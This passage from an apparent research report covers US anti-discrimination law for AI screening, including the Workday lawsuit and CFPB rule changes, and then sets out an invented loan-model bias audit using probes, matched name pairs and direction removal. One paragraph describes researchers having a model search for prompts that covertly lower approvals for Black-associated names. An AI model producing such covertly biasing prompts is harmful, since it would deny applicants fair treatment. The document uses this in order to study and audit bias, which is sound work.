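| Car loans, credit cards and other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The CFPB rejects it, but courts may disagree |

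In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. Repeal would not change the Fair Housing Act, so the mortgage lender in this report's main example could still face a disparate-impact claim.

State law may cover loans unrelated to housing. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong laws. In May 2026, Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects in housing. A national lender may therefore need to keep checking for disparities even if federal regulators have stopped asking about them.

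### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent test of these rules for AI is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, once in less than an hour. He alleges that Workday's tools disproportionately reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40.

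Workday did not decide whom to hire, so Mobley had to explain why it should be liable. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that he argued Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on this theory. After two rounds of motions to dismiss, Mobley was left with disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability.

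In May 2025 the judge preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action on the age claim for applicants aged 40 and over. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, she treated the use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a unified policy whose effects the applicants could try to prove together.

Workday then argued that the federal age-discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken this view, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin let the claims continue, and in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

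In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She let one applicant's disability claim proceed, which alleges that the tools can treat patterns such as medical leave as signs of illness. She dismissed another applicant's claim of bias against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it. For the same reason, she struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants.

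The hearing on whether to certify a class is set for March 2027. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate. So far, the court has ruled only on which claims can continue and what evidence the parties must hand over.

### Whether the effect standard suits algorithms

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that disparate-impact law works better for algorithms than for the human decision-makers it originally covered. Their main comparison is with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a class action by about 1.5 million women because it found no common way in which thousands of managers had used their discretion. With an algorithm, a claimant can point to one process, run it on many applicants and compare the results. The claimant can also change an input, run it again and measure whether the disparity shrinks.

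In their view, a model's opacity hurts the employer more than the claimant. The claimant needs only the model's inputs and outputs for the first step, while an employer that cannot explain its model will struggle to show that the model is necessary. They add that human judgement is also opaque.

This argument is persuasive for a single model with fixed settings, but Kim and Eisler overstate how uniform AI screening is. Karvonen and Marks found that the size of a racial gap can depend on the company details in the prompt, so two employers could buy the same model and get different disparities. The practice to test is the whole system, including the prompt, the cut-off and the applicants it screens.

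Banks and colleagues agree that disparate impact is the main legal tool for addressing unintended disparities, but they consider it poorly suited to AI. They worry about the conflict between accuracy and equality, and also about groups that the law does not recognise. A model might disadvantage people with a certain combination of browser, address and shopping habits. Some of these groups would closely match a racial group, while others would only partly overlap with one or match no protected category.

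The two essays differ mainly in what they expect of the doctrine. Kim and Eisler ask whether a claimant could detect a disparity between recognised groups, and algorithms make that easier. Banks and colleagues also want the law to determine which disparities are acceptable, a harder question that no one can answer by rerunning a model.

### The objection about racial balancing

Critics object that the effect standard encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. An employer worried about its selection rates might adopt the Adjusted model above, which gives some applicants a bonus because of their race. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the disparate-impact rules in Title VII "place a racial thumb on the scales". The CFPB makes a similar argument about lenders, and adds that the rules burden AI developers and could discourage models that would expand access to credit.

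Opponents of the CFPB's rule replied that the bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing by race. They also argued that a loan to one person does not necessarily take one away from another, unlike a place at a university. The law does not require equal selection rates, since an employer or lender can keep a practice it can justify. But justifying a practice in court is expensive and uncertain, so some companies might prefer to equalise their numbers. How often companies do this is an empirical question, and both sides argue mostly from incentives.

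Scalia was writing about *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better than Black ones. The city said it feared a disparate-impact claim, but the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. Banks and colleagues warn that the same reasoning could apply to an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model and retrains the model to reduce it. They think the risk grew in April 2026, when the Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* sharply narrowed the use of an effects test in drawing voting districts.

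*Ricci* can also be read more narrowly, as protecting the expectations of firefighters who had studied for months and taken the exam before the city discarded the results. An employer that compares several models before using any of them upsets no such expectations, and it can pick one that never adjusts a score by race. This reading would also fit Pauline Kim's argument that developers may consider race while designing a model, but it is unclear whether the current Court would agree.

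### What this does to internal evidence

A claimant can complete the first step without looking inside a model, so internal evidence matters most in the second and third. If removing a model's representation of career breaks greatly reduces the gap between men and women but barely changes how well the scores predict performance, the employer would find it hard to argue that it needs to penalise career breaks. The claimant could also propose the edited model as an alternative.

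Karvonen and Marks tested an edit that removed race and gender directions, and it could serve as an alternative in the same way. It would remove the part of a gap that comes from the model's response to race or gender, but would probably leave much of the part that comes from unequal qualifications.

If only intentional discrimination is unlawful, the same experiments prove less. Patching might show that a credit model uses shopping habits as a proxy for race, but under the new Regulation B the borrower would also have to show that someone designed or applied that proxy intending to favour or harm a group. As with other claims about intent, the company's records would then be the most important evidence.

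The change may also reduce how much evidence exists. Under an effects test, a lender has reason to look for disparities and fix them before someone sues. Without an effects test, a lender that tests its model may gain little legal protection and create a record that it knew about a disparity. Many companies still have reason to test because of other laws, but they also have reason to keep the results confidential.

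In May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Workday case ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and that the purpose of the tests was to provide legal advice. Publishing a fact sheet that mentioned the tests did not waive the privilege. PYMNTS gives a different account of one point, reporting that Workday had to hand over historical data underlying its audits.

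The plaintiffs also asked for data on applicants to Workday's customers. The judge refused because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand, though some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Workday had to give the plaintiffs its reports to the government about its own workforce. Those reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they contain little information about how its model scores applicants to other companies.

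A separate privilege in Regulation B restricts how agencies and applicants can use a lender's self-tests in discrimination cases, provided that the lender corrects any likely violations it finds. The privilege covers tests that generate new information, such as trials with fictitious applicants, but not ordinary loan files.

Applicants have much less information. They see only their own result and may not know that a model was involved. If the model's weights are public, an outside researcher can repeat every test in this report, but would still need the employer's prompt, cut-off and applicants to estimate the effect on real people. For a commercial model, outsiders can usually test only the outputs.

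Kim and Eisler propose three remedies. Testers could send fictitious applications to screening systems and sue over what they find, as they already can in housing. Companies could be required to report outcomes by race and sex. Regulators could gain the right to inspect those totals without seeing source code. Fictitious applications would mainly reveal whether a model treats similar people differently. A disparate-impact claim also needs outcomes for real applicants, which only the reporting and inspection proposals would supply.

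## From test results to a verdict: a worked audit

Consider an invented lender that screens loan applications with a language model. The forms include applicants' names but not their race, and most names are typical of one of two groups, A or B. An auditor with full access to the model gets these results, also invented:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe for group membership | 94% accuracy, against 50% for guessing and 55% on a control task with random labels |
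| 1,000 matched pairs | 60 denials only under the group-B name, 20 only under the group-A name |
| Same pairs, group direction removed | 24 and 20 |
| Same pairs, random direction removed | 58 and 21 |
| Real applicants, 2,000 per group | 50% approval for group A, 38% for group B |

The probe shows that group membership is easy to read from the activations. Its low score on the control task makes it unlikely that the probe just memorised names. Neither result shows whether membership affects the model's decisions.

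The matched pairs do show an effect. If the names made no difference on average, the 80 pairs with differing decisions should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 8 times in a million. The gap is 40 / 1,000, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 5.7.

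Removing the group direction cuts the gap to 0.4 points, while removing a random direction leaves it at 3.7. The uncertainty in the 3.6-point fall depends on which pairs changed, so the auditor needs to keep each pair's result. If the removal made the decisions agree in 36 of the 60 pairs and changed nothing else, the interval for the fall is 2.4 to 4.8 points.

The name therefore changes the model's decisions, largely through the represented attribute. The direction could still encode something else associated with the names, such as social class.

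### Why the name does not explain the whole gap

Among real applicants the gap is 12 points, three times the matched gap. If all the matched applications came from group B's real applicants, giving those applicants group-A names would raise their approval rate from 38% to about 42%, still 8 points below group A's rate.

The remaining 8 points come from other differences between the groups' applications. Some, such as existing debts, may reflect real differences in credit risk. Others, such as postcodes, may be proxies for group membership that a name swap leaves unchanged. The model might penalise certain postcodes directly, or it might infer group membership from them and penalise that.

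To tell these apart, the auditor could remove the group direction while the model scores the real applicants. If the gap fell from 12 points to 6, the represented attribute would account for about 6 points, 2 more than the auditor found by swapping names. The model would probably be inferring membership from other parts of the form as well. If the gap fell only to 8, the auditor should check whether each individual feature predicts repayment within each group.

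### The verdict under each legal standard

In a disparate treatment claim, the matched pairs are strong evidence of causation. In 60 of the 1,000 applications, the model denied the loan under the group-B name but would have approved it under the group-A name. Some of these were probably borderline, as the 20 reversals in the other direction suggest, but chance cannot explain the imbalance. The tests can't show whether anyone at the lender intended the imbalance, so a US claimant would also need evidence such as the company's records. A British claimant would not have to prove intent.

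For disparate impact, the ratio of approval rates is 38 / 50 = 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold, which is only a rough guide for loans. The 12-point gap is nearly eight times its standard error, so a disparity clearly exists. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.71 to 0.82, so the auditor can't be sure the true ratio is below 0.8.

The lender could still defend its criteria as necessary for predicting repayment. The claimant could reply by proposing the same model with the group direction removed. If the removal raised group B's approval rate to 42% and left group A's at 50%, the ratio would be 0.84. The proposal would be persuasive only if the edited model predicted repayment about as well as the original.

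The type of loan determines whether the claimant could bring the case. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims for mortgages, but the CFPB's new rule does not allow them for other credit. Rouzer (2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the CFPB's changes in federal court on 29 October 2026. The Federal Trade Commission has joined the agencies that no longer enforce disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

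### Other patterns of results

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probe score, no matched gap | Group membership is readable | Small effects, effects that cancel out, effects under other prompts | More pairs with the lender's real prompt, recording scores as well as decisions |
| Matched gap survives removal | The name changes decisions | Incomplete removal, a backup copy, or something else the name suggests | A new probe after removal, removal at every layer, names matched on class |
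| Only steering changes decisions | The model can respond to the direction | Whether natural differences matter | Matched pairs, then steering at strengths near 1 with control vectors of equal length |
| Equal group rates, large matched gap | The name changes decisions | Why the overall rates are equal | Comparison of credit risk between the groups |
| Unequal group rates, no matched gap | Other parts of the applications produce the disparity | Proxies or real differences in risk | Removal of suspect features, and a check that each predicts repayment within groups |

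Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model fits the first pattern. They calculate that if names had no average effect, a split at least as uneven as the model's 12 to 10 would occur 83% of the time.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found something similar when Mistral-7B answered survey questions as members of different demographic groups. In one attention head, groups whose real members gave similar answers also had similar activations. Yet replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their total error. The clearest causal effect was for combinations of race and political ideology, which the model represented less faithfully than most. Robbani patched one layer at a time, so copies of the demographic information in other layers could have hidden further effects.

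In the second pattern, the split might be 57 to 21 after removal. The auditor should first suspect that the removal was incomplete. When Canby and colleagues tested INLP on BERT's final layer, the setting with the best overall reliability had a completeness of only 0.33. If a new probe still identifies the group with 85% accuracy after removal, the unchanged gap is very weak evidence that the model ignores the attribute. If the new probe scores 50%, the model may be using a nonlinear signal, a copy of the attribute elsewhere in the network, or the social class that the name suggests.

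If only steering changes decisions, the auditor has found a possible vulnerability, and new prompts are a more realistic test of it. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for prompts that would lower approvals for Black-associated names without openly asking for this. The best prompts from two of the four searches included an instruction to consider applicants' names, and produced gaps of about 28 and 22 points on new applications. The best prompts from the other two did not mention names, and produced gaps of about 8 and 2 points. Much of the largest effect may therefore come from the instruction to consider names, which would make it weak evidence of a bias already in the model.

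In the fourth pattern, the lender approves 45% of each group, but the matched pairs still split 60 to 20. About 49% of group B's applicants would be approved under group-A names, so their applications must be stronger in other respects. An audit of approval rates would find no disparity. But the evidence of disparate treatment would be as strong as before, because equal approval rates do not help an applicant who was denied a loan over their name.

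### How many pairs and how many names

The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. If decisions differ in about 8% of pairs, as in the invented audit, an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap requires about 400 pairs. A 2-point gap requires about 1,600, and a 1-point gap about 6,300. *Biases in the Blind Spot* detected effects of roughly 2 to 6 points in loan, hiring and admissions decisions, and used between 766 and 2,500 applications for each attribute it tested.

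These calculations treat every pair as independent, which overstates their precision if the auditor reuses names. Suppose the 1,000 pairs contain only 20 combinations of names, each used on 50 applications. If two combinations produce most of the extra denials, the result may reflect those names rather than the groups.

Robbani's experiment shows how much the choice of statistical unit can matter. It used 240 test items for each of six types of demographic identity, but these came from only 12 pairs of identities with 20 questions each. Patching had a significant effect for four of the six types when the items were treated as independent, even after correcting for the search across 32 layers, but for none when the 12 pairs were treated as the units.

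The stricter analysis uses a sign-flip test. It averages the effect within each pair, then recalculates the overall effect for all 4,096 possible combinations of signs on the 12 averages. If patching has no consistent effect, positive and negative signs are equally likely, so the *p*-value is the share of combinations with an overall effect at least as large as the observed one. A loan auditor could run the same test on combinations of names.

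A null result also needs enough data. After removal, the invented audit's gap was 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.7. If the auditor had decided beforehand that any gap under 1 point was negligible, they could not declare the gap closed, because the interval extends past 1. If the estimate stayed at 0.4, the auditor would need about 4,700 pairs to bring the upper limit down to 1. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that failing to find a significant effect in its control conditions does not show that the effect is practically zero.

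### Fixing the tests in advance

An auditor who can choose the layer, direction, names and measure after seeing the results can nearly always find an apparent effect. The remedy is to record these choices first. For each model it studied, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) fixed the division of the data, the layers to test, the method for finding the direction, six predictions and the numerical result that would count as a pass. The researchers saved this plan in version control before computing any result on the held-out data, and they reported the predictions that failed.

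Unplanned analyses can still be useful if the report labels them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) calls an analysis exploratory if it had no decision rule beforehand, and post hoc if the researchers thought of the claim after seeing the result. When a clear trend misses its planned threshold, the paper reports both the failure and the size of the trend. In the loan audit, the main matched-pair test and the two removals should be in the plan. If the auditor later notices that the gap is largest for small loans, that is a hypothesis to test on new applications.

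The plan also has to specify when testing will stop. Someone who checks after every 100 pairs and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05 has about a 19% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 pairs, rather than the intended 5%. *Biases in the Blind Spot* avoided this by planning its checks in advance and requiring much stronger evidence at the early ones. It also abandoned tests that had almost no chance of succeeding. Together, the two rules cut the cost by about a third.

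Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid no matter how often the researcher checks the results. But for a proportion measured on 1,000 tests, the simplest version widens the margin of error from 4.3 to 9.5 percentage points. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the variation in the data needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest one.

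### Searching many layers and directions

Suppose the auditor removes a direction at each of 48 layers in turn and tests the effect at a 5% threshold each time. If the tests were independent and no layer mattered, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each layer would need a *p*-value below about 0.001.

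Neighbouring layers contain similar information, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary, so a max-statistic test is more suitable. The auditor shuffles the group labels, repeats the whole search and records the best result, then does this many times. The best result with the real labels has to beat nearly all of these. Robbani used this test to search 1,024 attention heads for one in which distances between groups matched differences in real survey answers. With shuffled labels, the threshold for the best head was a correlation between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of identity. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore look impressive even if no head contained anything relevant.

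Sparse autoencoders make the problem worse because they supply thousands of features to search. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compared features with artificial decoys that had similar statistical properties but no link to the task. Only about 25% of the highly active features in one layer appeared to contain information relevant to the task.

As with probes, the auditor can avoid the correction by searching on one set of applications and testing only the best candidate on another, but should still report how many candidates they searched.

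### Comparing the model with a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that methods for studying neural networks produce similar errors, and recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights.

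The test works as follows:

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the result, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Replace the weights with random ones, keeping the network's design, and repeat the analysis.
3. Do this *B* times, and count the number *k* of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

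Méloux and colleagues applied this to probes that judged whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. As in Hewitt and Liang's experiment with ELMo, random layers preserved much of the information in the words.

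In the loan audit, suppose probes on 20 random networks score at most 70%. The probe's 94% score on the trained model would then suggest that training made group membership easier to read. If probes on the random networks reached 93%, the 94% would show little more than a link between names and group.

Even then, the finding about decisions would stand, since a trained model can deny loans because of information that was already easy to read from the input. The random-network control matters most for claims about what a model has learned to represent, while the matched pairs and the removal controls matter more for claims about use. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the later layers would test more specifically what those layers add.

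### What the audit report must disclose

*Position* (2026), a proposal for rules at machine-learning conferences, asks researchers to state at the outset whether a claim is causal or only about an association, and to number the assumptions behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that they should specify the exact quantity measured, the interventions used and the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. Asiaee's checklist also asks for the population of inputs and an interval for every estimate. For a loan model, these requirements would mean disclosing:

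- **System:** the model version, prompt, cut-off and source of the applications.
- **Claim:** whether the attribute is decodable, can change the output, or changes decisions on real applications.
- **Cues:** the names used, how often each appears, and what else they may suggest.
- **Intervention:** the layers, tokens and direction, the replacement value or strength, and a check of how complete and selective it was.
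- **Results:** both counts of differing pairs, the approval rates of real applicants, and confidence intervals.
- **Controls:** the results for random directions, scrambled labels and swaps within the same group.
- **Search:** every layer, direction and prompt tried, which tests the auditor planned, and which failed.
- **Assumptions:** what each conclusion depends on, and how it would change if an assumption were wrong.

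A single grade can't replace these details, but it can discourage overstatement. *Case Study*, an online assessment of probing, calls a claim based only on a probe "proposed". An intervention can raise the claim to "causally suggestive". To count as "mechanistically supported", the claim also needs control tasks and agreement between different methods. The invented audit has an intervention and a control task, so it mainly lacks a second internal method that agrees with the first. Patching the group direction between matched applications would provide one if it changed the decisions by about as much as the removal did.

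The auditor should also state how the findings would change if an assumption fails. If the group direction represents social class as well as race, the matched gap would still be 4 points and would still disappear when the direction is removed. But the auditor would have to withdraw the claim that the model responds specifically to race, and report instead that it responds to some difference between the two sets of names.
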